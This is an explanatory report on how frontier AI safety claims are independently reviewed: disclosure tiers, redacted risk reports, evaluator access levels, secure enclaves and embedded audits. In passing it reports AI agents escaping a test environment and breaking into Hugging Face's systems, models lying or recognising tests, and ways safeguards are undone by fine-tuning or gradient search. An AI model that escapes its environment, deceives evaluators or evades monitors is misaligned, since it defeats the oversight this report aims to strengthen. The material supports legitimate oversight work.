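The label "Confidentially Reviewed" could also mislead, because it does not show whether the panel approved the claim without reservation or attached serious caveats.

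The labels are also hard to apply because they cover whole papers, while the tiers classify individual claims. The invented submission about Frontier-7B has one claim in each tier, so it is unclear which label it would carry. "Restricted Claim" would also apply whether the authors could not arrange a review or had refused to publish harmless evidence. Labelling each claim, with a brief explanation, would be more useful.

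### Anthropic's layered risk reports

Some developers already show different versions of their evidence to different people. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic may redact material to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason, which will often be very general.

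At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full report. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received it. They now get a version with minimal redactions, because the company decided that some information relevant to the risks was too sensitive to share so widely.

Anthropic's policy on outside reviewers is fairly demanding when it applies. Reviewers must have expertise in dangerous-capability testing and good reasons to be candid, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. At least one reviewer sees each section, with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report on the quality of the reasoning, any disagreements and whether the public redactions were justified. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but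 may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review.

However, Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if a report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. The model would have to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI would have to be dramatically accelerating AI progress.
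- It is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agreed with its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its responsible scaling officer, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, can make that finding.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, calls "highly capable" a very high bar in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It is also the wrong test for some claims. A report could rely on heavily redacted evidence to conclude that a model was below the threshold for novel biological weapons, and this alone would not require a review.

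The Trust can fill that gap. Since April 29, 2026, it has been able to request an external review and has had to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic 2026, version history). But it may request a private review, which could leave the public no better informed. The Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In that report, Anthropic accepted that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors, but found that they did not meet its novel-weapons threshold. It also redacted an incident. An outside opinion on the threshold finding and the redaction would have been valuable.

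Anthropic has sometimes gone beyond its minimum. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR had also seen five passages missing from the public version when it later reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). METR tried to mark each conclusion that drew on non-public evidence. The later review was close to the controlled tier, but it covered one section of a report on several kinds of risk.

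Marked redactions have limits too. The contents page of Anthropic's February report lists "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that something is missing but not what it concerned. A redaction mark also doesn't help if the company never put the information in the report. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* took a moderately positive view of the August report on the assumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the public version also have to assume.

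### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's code gives a regulator much more information than it gives the public. The code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with parts of the EU AI Act. Its safety rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require each signatory to send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it receives an interim report. Companies may redact the model report only where national security law requires them to.

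In the report, the company must include all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks and explain how it ran and scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

Five samples would rarely expose an uncommon problem. If 1% of a model's answers were dangerous, five samples would have about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99^5) of including at least one. The AI Office can ask for more, and about 300 would raise the chance to 95%. Unless the office follows up, the samples are useful mainly for showing what a test looked like.

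The public may get much less. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish one for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. The code's commitments apply only to the companies, so they do not require the AI Office to announce whether it found the evidence convincing.

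| Scheme | Who sees the fuller evidence | What the public sees | Effect on the claim if the public cannot see the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS proposal | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A summary, the reasons for redactions and the reviewers' statement | Qualified if outsiders review the evidence, context only if they do not |
| Anthropic's policy | At least 200 employees, and outside reviewers when a review takes place | A risk report with marked redactions, and the reviewers' comments if the review is public | None required |
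| EU code | The AI Office | A summary, where necessary | None required |

The main difference is in the last column. Anthropic, or a company publishing a summary under the EU code, can redact the evidence for a reassuring conclusion without changing the conclusion. Right-scaling could be added to either scheme without requiring companies to publish more. They would only have to mark the conclusions that depend on evidence no outsider has reviewed, and word them more cautiously.

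### Objections to a conference rule

Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that only the public tier requires publication, in reply to developers who might object that the most important evidence is too dangerous to share. They add that other fields already rely on experts to review sensitive material in confidence. Medical ethics boards examine patients' data, cleared scientists review classified research, and security teams study software flaws before anyone announces them.

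The reply addresses the risk of publication better than the risk of leaks, since every extra reader adds some risk. The software comparison is also imperfect. Researchers usually disclose a software flaw once the company has fixed it, but nobody can issue a fix for knowledge of how to make a pathogen. Reviews of tests of whether an AI model can help make weapons would therefore have to stay confidential indefinitely, so the small groups with security clearances used for classified research are a closer comparison.

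Another objection is that frontier developers do not need peer review, because they can publish on their own websites and still influence governments. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies submit major technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that corporate publication does not, and that regulators recognise the difference. The rule would apply only when a company sought that legitimacy.

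That defence of the rule is fair, but the rule doesn't cover most safety claims, because developers usually make them in system cards. Anthropic could sell Claude Opus 5.5 and report its CB-2 finding in a system card, whatever NeurIPS required. Conferences are also too slow to influence many releases. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines set a main review period of May 29 to June 25, followed by several more weeks of assessment, while Anthropic released two sets of models within three weeks in September.

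The remaining worry is that stricter rules would drive companies to publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that developers already combine public reports, redactions and disclosure to trusted outsiders, so the rules would mostly standardize existing practice. They add that readers learn something about a claim if the company cannot meet even the controlled tier's requirements.

A company's failure to meet the standard would be informative only if people knew about it, and a company that never submits a paper leaves no record of having failed. It could also submit a paper about its model's abilities to NeurIPS and publish the safety claim only on its website. In that case the rule would mainly affect academics and independent evaluators, who are often more open already.

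A conference rule could still affect system cards indirectly. System cards cite research and benchmarks from NeurIPS, and other leading conferences adopted its earlier reproducibility checklist. If researchers became used to seeing a tier beside each claim, regulators and large customers could ask developers to label the claims in their system cards the same way. This is plausible but depends on people outside the conference choosing to act.

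### Whether anyone has adopted it

As of October 2026, no venue, including NeurIPS, appears to have adopted the tiers, the labels or any other part of the proposal. Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote their paper for the NeurIPS position paper track, but acceptance there would not change the conference's rules. Papers for the December 2026 conference went through their main review in the summer, so a first phase could not realistically begin before 2027.

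That phase would need few new arrangements. NeurIPS already rejects papers that omit its author checklist, and the organisers could add the five questions on safety claims to it without setting up a panel or signing confidentiality agreements. The controlled tier needs a panel, confidentiality agreements and institutions willing to do the reviewing.

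## What reviewers need access to

Before a developer shows confidential evidence to a review panel, the two sides have to agree on what the panel may see and do, which depends on the claim being checked. A panel can check a refusal rate by sending the model prompts, but it can't tell from prompts whether the company had finished its tests when it decided to release the model.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three aspects of access: model access, model information and time. Model access is what outside evaluators can do with the model, from sending it prompts to altering its inner workings. Model information is what the developer tells them about the training data, the product's set-up, the safeguards and its own tests.

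Evaluators need access to the model, information about it, and time, and more of one does not fully make up for a lack of another. A hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be very hard to find through prompts, even for evaluators who have the full training data. Evaluators with only a few days cannot make much use of a thousand pages of records.

### From prompts to weights

Each step towards the model's inner workings lets evaluators check more, and exposes more.

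| Access | A claim it makes checkable | A security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to the released model | The model refuses a stated share of harmful requests | Jailbreaks that evaluators find could leak |
| A version with safeguards removed | The model lacks a dangerous ability, even when it does not refuse | Someone could misuse a model that answers everything |
| Output probabilities | The chance of a particular harmful answer is below a stated figure | The numbers can reveal details of the model's design |
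| Internal activations (the numbers a model computes while producing an answer) | A monitor that reads the model's internal state can detect its lies | An outsider could reconstruct parts of the model |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | The developer removed an ability and did not merely hide it | The training examples would help an attacker do the same |
| Weights | The safeguards withstand automated attacks designed around the model's inner workings | Someone could steal the model |

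With "black-box" access, reviewers can only send a model prompts and read its answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that a model has too many possible inputs to try them all, so the results depend on which ones the evaluators think of. Their argument is compatible with *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and points out its advantages: queries are easy to repeat, and the answers show how the system really behaves.

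Evaluators can test a model's ability directly if its safeguards are removed. If they can also read the model's written reasoning, they have a better chance of telling whether it is refusing a task or is unable to do it.

Output probabilities make rare answers easier to measure. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a dangerous answer begins with three tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01. The chance of getting all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.1%. An evaluator who saw only the answers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that opening at least once. However, the calculation covers only one wording, and a model could give the same dangerous advice in many others.

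Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that someone could use these numbers to work out the width of the model's internal layers. They think legal agreements could plausibly control this risk.

Fine-tuning a model tests how easily its safeguards can be removed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. If evaluators can restore a harmful ability with so little training, so could anyone who stole the model.

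Evaluators who have a model's weights can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to an input would alter the output. A program can use gradients to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards, including strings of apparent nonsense that human testers would be unlikely to try. A model that withstands this search has passed a harder test than one that withstands only human testers, although a better search might still succeed.

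Developers can provide all this access without handing over the weights. Evaluators send their code to the developer's servers and receive only the results, an arrangement Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box access". In their comparison, it allows every technique that unrestricted access to the weights allows, except copying them. They caution that nobody has yet settled how to build an interface that is flexible enough for evaluators and secure enough for developers.

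### How much the extra access helps

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much extra access helps auditors. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to perform audits, and varied how much of the audited model each probe had access to, how many examples it had and how large it was.

One task was to detect lies told by four open language models. The score was the probability that a probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no access to the model's internals, 0.92 with only 100 examples and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and access to one layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

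The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training examples. With the most data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. The models in the training examples had been instructed to lie, and the probes may have partly learned to recognise the effects of that instruction. A developer's claim that its model does not deceive users mainly concerns lies that nobody requested. A probe's high score on instructed lies is weak evidence about unrequested ones, however deep the reviewer's access.

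More queries and larger probes helped more than internal access in estimating how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people, because that difference lies entirely in the model's outputs. A refusal rate also lies entirely in the outputs, so an evaluator checking one would probably gain more from extra queries than from access to the model's activations.

### What developers now provide

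Casper and colleagues reported that publicly known, voluntary outside audits of leading proprietary models had until then relied mainly on black-box access. Some evaluators have since received more access. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details such as known weaknesses and classifier scores. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact with both bodies during critical phases. CAISI has also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release, according to CIO Dive.

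In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box methods, which require the deepest access, on closed models. The researchers relied on public information, so they could have missed a private arrangement.

They propose three access levels. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Model access | Main information | Time | Where it might suit |
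|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, several checkpoints, a version without refusal training, written reasoning, filters switched on or off | Instructions and tools the product uses, dangerous topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, output probabilities, classifier responses | Detailed methods of the company's own tests, settings used in the product | At least 20 business days | Large gains in ability |
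| AL3 | Activations, gradients, full access to the classifiers | Full internal test reports and transcripts, contents of the training data, staff access rules | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, where the release decision depends on the results |

The levels are meant to define the "appropriate" access that the EU code of practice calls for but does not define concretely. Charnock and colleagues believe that AL2 is clearly feasible for developers. But even AL1 requires much more time than evaluators often get, as METR's work on Claude Opus 5.5 and SecureBio's on Astra showed.

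Papers also define access terms differently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class most of it as grey-box, meaning limited access to a model's internals. Readers can't tell from the term "grey-box access" alone whether evaluators could fine-tune the model, so a report should list what the evaluators could do.

To reduce the security risks, Charnock and colleagues recommend measures that other industries already use:

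- **Technical:** keep the model on the developer's servers, give evaluators temporary accounts with only the access they need, and log what they open.
- **Legal:** agree confidentiality terms and rules of engagement before the work starts.
- **Physical:** screen the evaluators and let them read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room on site.

These measures take up staff time and do little about what evaluators remember. Someone who reviews several companies could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

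### Records and staff

To check a claim about a company's own conduct, reviewers need documents and people, and different claims call for different records.

| Claim about conduct | What reviewers would examine |
|---|---|
| "We tested this version before deciding to release it" | Test logs, version records and the dated release decision |
| "We followed our safety framework" | Release checklists, records of concerns that staff raised, interviews with the people involved |
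| "We have no undisclosed model of this size" | Records of how the company used its computing power |
| "We act on signs of misuse" | Incident reports, monitoring logs and a sample of the cases that staff reviewed |

Interviews matter because practice can differ from written policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of a company whose staff describe a habit of cutting corners that its documents do not show.

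The same paper warns that reviewers' conclusions can be correct for what they examined but not for the company as a whole. They may find the flagship product well controlled but never examine an internal research model that has wider permissions and fewer safeguards. They may also test a model with filters that the company loosens a week later.

Companies can mislead reviewers by choosing which records to hand over. Reviewers can draw a random sample of logs instead, but this works only if the list they draw from is complete. Compute accounting, which tracks how a company used its computing power, offers a partial check on completeness. If the records account for only 90% of the computing time, the other 10% could have gone to an undisclosed training run, or the bookkeeping could just be poor. Where a company refuses access without good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors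 draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may.

Outside investigators' access to a company can be narrow even after a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Six days on site may be enough to reconstruct an event from logs, but without access to the model, the researchers could not rerun the situation to see how readily the model would behave that way again.

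### AI Assurance Levels

An access level (AL) describes what a developer provides. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by contrast, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. For example, evaluators with complete access to a model's internals for three weeks would have AL3-style model access but fall far short of the third assurance level.

| Level | Duration | What auditors get | What the audit can and cannot catch |
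|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Catches obvious dangers and glaring gaps. Takes the company's statements largely on trust |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to internals, samples of training and test logs, compute records, interviews across the company | Catches negligence and selective reporting in the areas examined. Can miss long-running concealment |
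| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, all relevant staff and decisions, continuous monitoring | Catches most concealment and undisclosed major training runs. Can miss extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Holds up against a well-resourced company that is trying to cheat. Can miss entirely new methods of evasion |

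The largest practical change is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests but mostly accept the company's account of everything else. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, and they rerun a sample of the company's tests to check that the company described them accurately. To test Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capabilities, AAL-1 auditors might give the model new biology tasks. AAL-2 auditors could also compare the published expert ratings with the original session records and confirm which version of the model the experts used.

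*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, it described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible, but suggested that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

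The levels help readers see what auditors took on trust, but nobody has measured how much more often an AAL-2 conclusion would be right than an AAL-1 conclusion. Several contributors also work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from wider auditing, which is a reason to treat the forecasts and cost estimates with some caution.

### What evaluators need to hide

Evaluators, like developers, keep their test questions private to prevent misuse and to keep the questions out of training data. Evaluators may also want to hide the scoring method, because a developer that knew it could improve the score without reducing the risk.

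Bucknall and colleagues compare this last problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars' software recognised an official emissions test and changed how the engine's controls worked. They point out that an AI developer would not need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is happening and keeps control of the model.

They use P_M for what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_M for what the owner needs to know from the evaluator. P_E and R_E are the evaluator's equivalents. If P_M and R_E overlap, the evaluator needs something that the owner wants to hide. If P_E and R_M overlap, the reverse is true. When both pairs overlap, there is a "mutual privacy problem".

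Reviewers often need access to model weights and training data that the developer needs to keep confidential. Reviewers also need to keep their test questions from the developer. The developer may not need to read those questions, but it does need to know that reviewers are staying within agreed limits. The obvious way to check is to monitor their work, which can reveal the questions.

In most outside tests, evaluators send their prompts to servers that the developer runs. The developer may promise not to keep the prompts, but evaluators cannot easily verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, responded by creating a "semi-private" set of questions for commercial models and holding back their fully private set. Evaluators also have little power to demand better terms, because the developer can withdraw. The AI Security Institute is a government body, but its *How we're working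 with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

Keeping evaluators' methods secret from the developer can also weaken the evaluation. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept this but argue that developers could provide much of the same help by giving evaluators more access and information. Evaluators might then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but the independence could be worth that time.

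### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that even the machine's operator should not be able to look inside. It lets two parties run a test together without showing each other the model or the questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a trial in 2024 by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK institute. It worked as follows:

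1. Each side supplied a fake version of its material, and a researcher used these to write the test code.
2. Both sides reviewed and signed the code without seeing the real material.
3. The enclave's hardware produced a signed record of the software it was running, a process called attestation. An outside service checked the signature.
4. The model and questions went into the enclave in encrypted form, and the test ran.
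5. The results went only to the approved recipient, and the enclave then shut down and erased what was left.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but the computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time writing and approving the test, even though everyone was on the same call.

The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for one of Anthropic's, and the test data were only five rows from a public biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

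A more realistic trial followed in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind let outsiders test a proprietary Gemini model this way. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an auditing organisation, tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

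This was an advance because both sides had real secrets to protect. But Flash-Lite is a lightweight model, and running a set of prepared prompts is simpler than red-teaming, in which experts spend days or weeks adapting each request to the last answer. The largest models run on many chips at once, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.

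Enclaves reduce the need for trust but don't remove it, because both parties still rely on the chip's design and on whoever checks the attestation. The 2026 trial ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on the attestation check to protect their prompts from Google. A developer that cannot see the prompts cannot watch for misuse, so its approval of the code beforehand matters more.

More trials are likely. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has agreed to use OpenMined's software in research on secure evaluations.

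### Proving which model was tested

A developer could show evaluators a cautious model and sell a less cautious one. As a simple first step, Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. This would help honest developers avoid confusion, but it wouldn't stop someone from deliberately attaching the same identifier to two different models.

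A cryptographic commitment would be harder to cheat. Before the test, the developer runs the file of weights through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing one number in the file almost certainly changes the string, and nobody can recover the weights from it. The enclave then hashes the model it has loaded, confirms that the two strings match and signs a record that includes the test code and the results.

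Linking that record to the product would also require attestations from the developer's servers, because customers cannot inspect the weights there. Anthropic has described a related technology, confidential inference, for showing that only servers proven trustworthy can read encrypted data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) lists checks against model swapping as a feature for future systems.

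Zero-knowledge proofs are another option. They could let a developer prove that a committed model produced a given answer without revealing the model, but Charnock and colleagues think the proofs probably need to become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably at scale.

A commitment to the weights also covers only part of the product. The developer could weaken the filters without changing the weights, so the commitment should include the filters and the model's standing instructions. Conversely, developers sometimes compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the string even if the model behaves almost identically. They would then have to show that compression had not changed the model in any way that mattered.

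Even a perfect record proves only that a particular test was run on a particular model and produced particular results. The 2024 trial, for example, would have proved only how GPT-2 performed on five rows of biology data, even if every safeguard had worked. A test may still have errors in its answer key or fail to draw out the model's full capabilities, and the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

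Hiding a test from the developer can make the test's faults harder to find. Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses in the 2026 trial, so it had no way to point out an ambiguous question or an unfair mark. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators' quality, and that tests in less sensitive fields could be more open. Evaluators could also have an independent specialist read the questions in confidence before the test.

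## How controlled review is run

Controlled review, in which approved outsiders examine evidence in confidence, needs rules on who the reviewers are, how long they have and what they may publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a detailed procedure for NeurIPS, but the conference has not adopted it. METR and a few other organisations already review AI companies' evidence, under terms they negotiate with each company.

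### The proposed procedure

A review would begin when authors ask for the controlled tier for one of their claims. It would then go through six steps:

1. The senior programme committee assigns the claim to a host, an institution that already has secure facilities. Claims about chemical or biological weapons would go to a national AI safety institute with the right expertise, claims about cyberattack to METR or a similar specialist, and claims about systemic risk to an academic partner. If no host clearly fits, two review the claim together.
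2. The authors have seven days to ask for a different host, for example because of a conflict of interest.
3. The authors send the host their evidence. For the invented test of Frontier-7B, this includes all 2,400 prompts, the judge model's instructions, the score for each answer, the reasons for the threshold and access to the exact checkpoint.
4. Reviewers sign confidentiality agreements and examine the evidence on the host's secure system, which logs what they open. They may not keep copies.
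5. The panel meets twice, first to decide whether the authors had good reason to ask for the controlled tier, and again to check their revisions.
6. The published paper includes a public adequacy statement, which gives the reviewers' verdict.

Choosing hosts by subject would mean that people who understand each claim review it. It would also avoid relying on a single government body, which could lose its funding or change its priorities. Authors could not pick a lenient host, because the committee would choose. Hosts might still apply different standards, so the panel would audit a sample of their verdicts and publish figures on how consistent they were.

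The proposal is unclear about who reaches the verdict. In one appendix, the NeurIPS panel examines the evidence and writes the statement. In another, the host's own reviewers do both, and the NeurIPS panel only checks that the statement fits the rules on disclosure tiers. A conference would have to settle this before a trial, since readers will want to know whose judgment they are relying on.

### Who may sit on the panel

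The panel would have five to seven members serving fixed three-year terms. In the main text, Vishwarupe and colleagues restrict membership to unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI safety institutes. In an appendix, they also admit researchers from evaluation organisations such as METR, provided no single frontier developer supplies most of the organisation's funding.

The difference matters because evaluation organisations have the most relevant experience but also work closely with developers. Under the main text, METR could host a review, but its staff could not sit on the panel.

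The funding limit in the appendix is also loose. An organisation could receive 49% of its income from one developer, or a third from each of three developers, and still qualify. Academics face a stricter rule, which excludes anyone who has received funding from a frontier developer in the previous 24 months.

Members would have to withdraw from a case if any of the following applied:

- They had written a paper with the authors in the past five years.
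- They had received funding from the authors' organisation in the past 24 months.
- They owned more of its shares than an ordinary index fund would hold.
- A close family member worked there.

These rules conflict with anonymous review. NeurIPS reviewers do not normally know who wrote a paper, so the host would remove the authors' names before passing the evidence to the panel. But members cannot withdraw from a case if they do not know whose it is. The host or the committee would have to compare each member's declared interests with the list of authors, and the protocol does not assign that job to anyone. Panel members might also recognise the developer from the model's answers.

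### What a panel could do in 40 to 60 hours

Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that the pilot's maximum of five papers would take the panel 200 to 300 hours in total, or 40 to 60 hours per paper. Each member would therefore spend roughly 6 to 12 hours on a paper.

That is not enough time to check everything in a large test. Reading the 2,400 answers in the Frontier-7B test at one minute each would take 40 hours, which could be the entire budget, so the panel would have to rely on a sample. If it read 200 answers chosen at random and found no dangerous one that the judge model had missed, the full set could still contain more than 30 missed dangerous answers (the 95% upper bound). That would be enough to overturn the verdict if the threshold were 24 dangerous answers, as in the earlier example.

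A panel could do more in the same time by focusing on the points most likely to change the conclusion. It could check that the threshold was fixed before the test, reread the answers that scored just below it, and rerun a few prompts on the checkpoint. Even so, its review would be closer to careful peer review than to an audit.

Claims without dangerous content could receive a lighter review, in which one reviewer with the right expertise signs the statement. Evidence involving weapons, cyberattack, deception or systemic-risk thresholds would not be eligible. From the third year, if requests exceeded capacity, the committee would reserve the full panel for the claims likely to affect policy most and send the rest to single reviewers or hosts.

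### The adequacy statement

The adequacy statement would run to between 200 and 500 words and cover five things:

- the tier the authors requested, and whether the panel agrees with it
- any caveats about specific claims
- the limits on scope that the authors should add
- which members withdrew from the case
- which institution hosted the review.

The panel would not have to include in its statement what evidence it examined or how long it spent. Two panels could both find a claim "adequately supported" when one had rerun part of the test and the other had read a summary of it. The template also has no place for dissent, so a four-to-three decision would look unanimous. Adding a sentence on each of these would take little work and reveal nothing dangerous.

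Members would sign by role rather than by name. This would protect them from pressure by developers but prevent readers from checking for conflicts of interest themselves.

### METR's reviews of risk reports

METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the nearest existing equivalent to an adequacy statement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) refers to several such reviews over the past year. The two reviews described earlier drew partly on material that the public could not see.

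METR also reviewed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026. The companies answered a detailed questionnaire and shared non-public information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR did not need their approval to publish. However, METR acknowledged that the public version leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission.

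Unmarked omissions are worse for readers than marked ones, because a reader who knows only that material is missing somewhere cannot tell which conclusions have less public support than they seem to. Anthropic's own policy is better on this point, since it commits the company to disclosing every redaction in its risk reports.

### Reviews inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, METR began sending staff to work inside AI companies, an arrangement called an embedded assessment. The evaluators have access to internal systems, staff and documents, ideally comparable to what the company's own risk-assessment team has. Three early examples differed considerably.

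| Review | People and time | Access | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents | A report on the findings |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, on the Hugging Face incident | Three people, six days | Transcripts and other records, but no queries to the main model and no direct access to relevant infrastructure data | A detailed report, with redactions by OpenAI |
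| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, on monitoring, July 21 to August 11, 2026 | Two people, about three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary |

METR's evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities at Anthropic. METR described one as very hard to notice without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, and Anthropic fixed another problem in less than 24 hours. This is good evidence that an outsider with inside access can find faults that a company has missed. One person examined only part of the system, so the review does not show how many vulnerabilities remained. METR does not mention any test of whether staff responded properly when the system raised an alert.

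The investigation of the Hugging Face incident began as a two-day visit. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI agreed to two further visits so that the evaluators could clarify questions and deal with weaknesses in early drafts of their report. The evaluators also requested and used a fuller set of transcripts. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

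OpenAI had a broad right to redact the evaluators' report, except for an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. The evaluators also explained how significant the redactions were, so readers could judge how much to discount the findings.

The evaluators in the third review made less public. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page private report. The two evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and they could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected future reviews to be more transparent.

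OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so the public has only the company's word for it. The review covered the monitoring system only as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was expanding the system while the evaluators worked.

### How long a review should last

Charnock and colleagues drew on these early reviews, and on inspections in other industries, to set out the main choices for future ones.

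| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A fixed period, until the work meets agreed criteria, or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing, if not continuous | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Regular intervals, with follow-up after serious incidents or major changes |
| Publication | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
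| Escalation of serious concerns | No formal route, a senior safety employee, the board or a similar body, or a government body | A senior employee, then the board. Government in exceptional cases, as the practice matures |

A fixed period is easiest to plan, but evaluators may not know how much time they need until they have seen the systems. The six-day investigation had to run three times as long as planned. A fixed review also goes out of date, because developers often change their internal models, tools and monitoring.

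If the developer chooses when reviews happen, it may pick times when it expects a good result. A regular schedule reduces that problem but gives the developer time to prepare. Unannounced visits, which inspectors of nuclear sites and food businesses use, would give a more typical picture. But an AI developer might need notice to vet the evaluators and arrange secure access.

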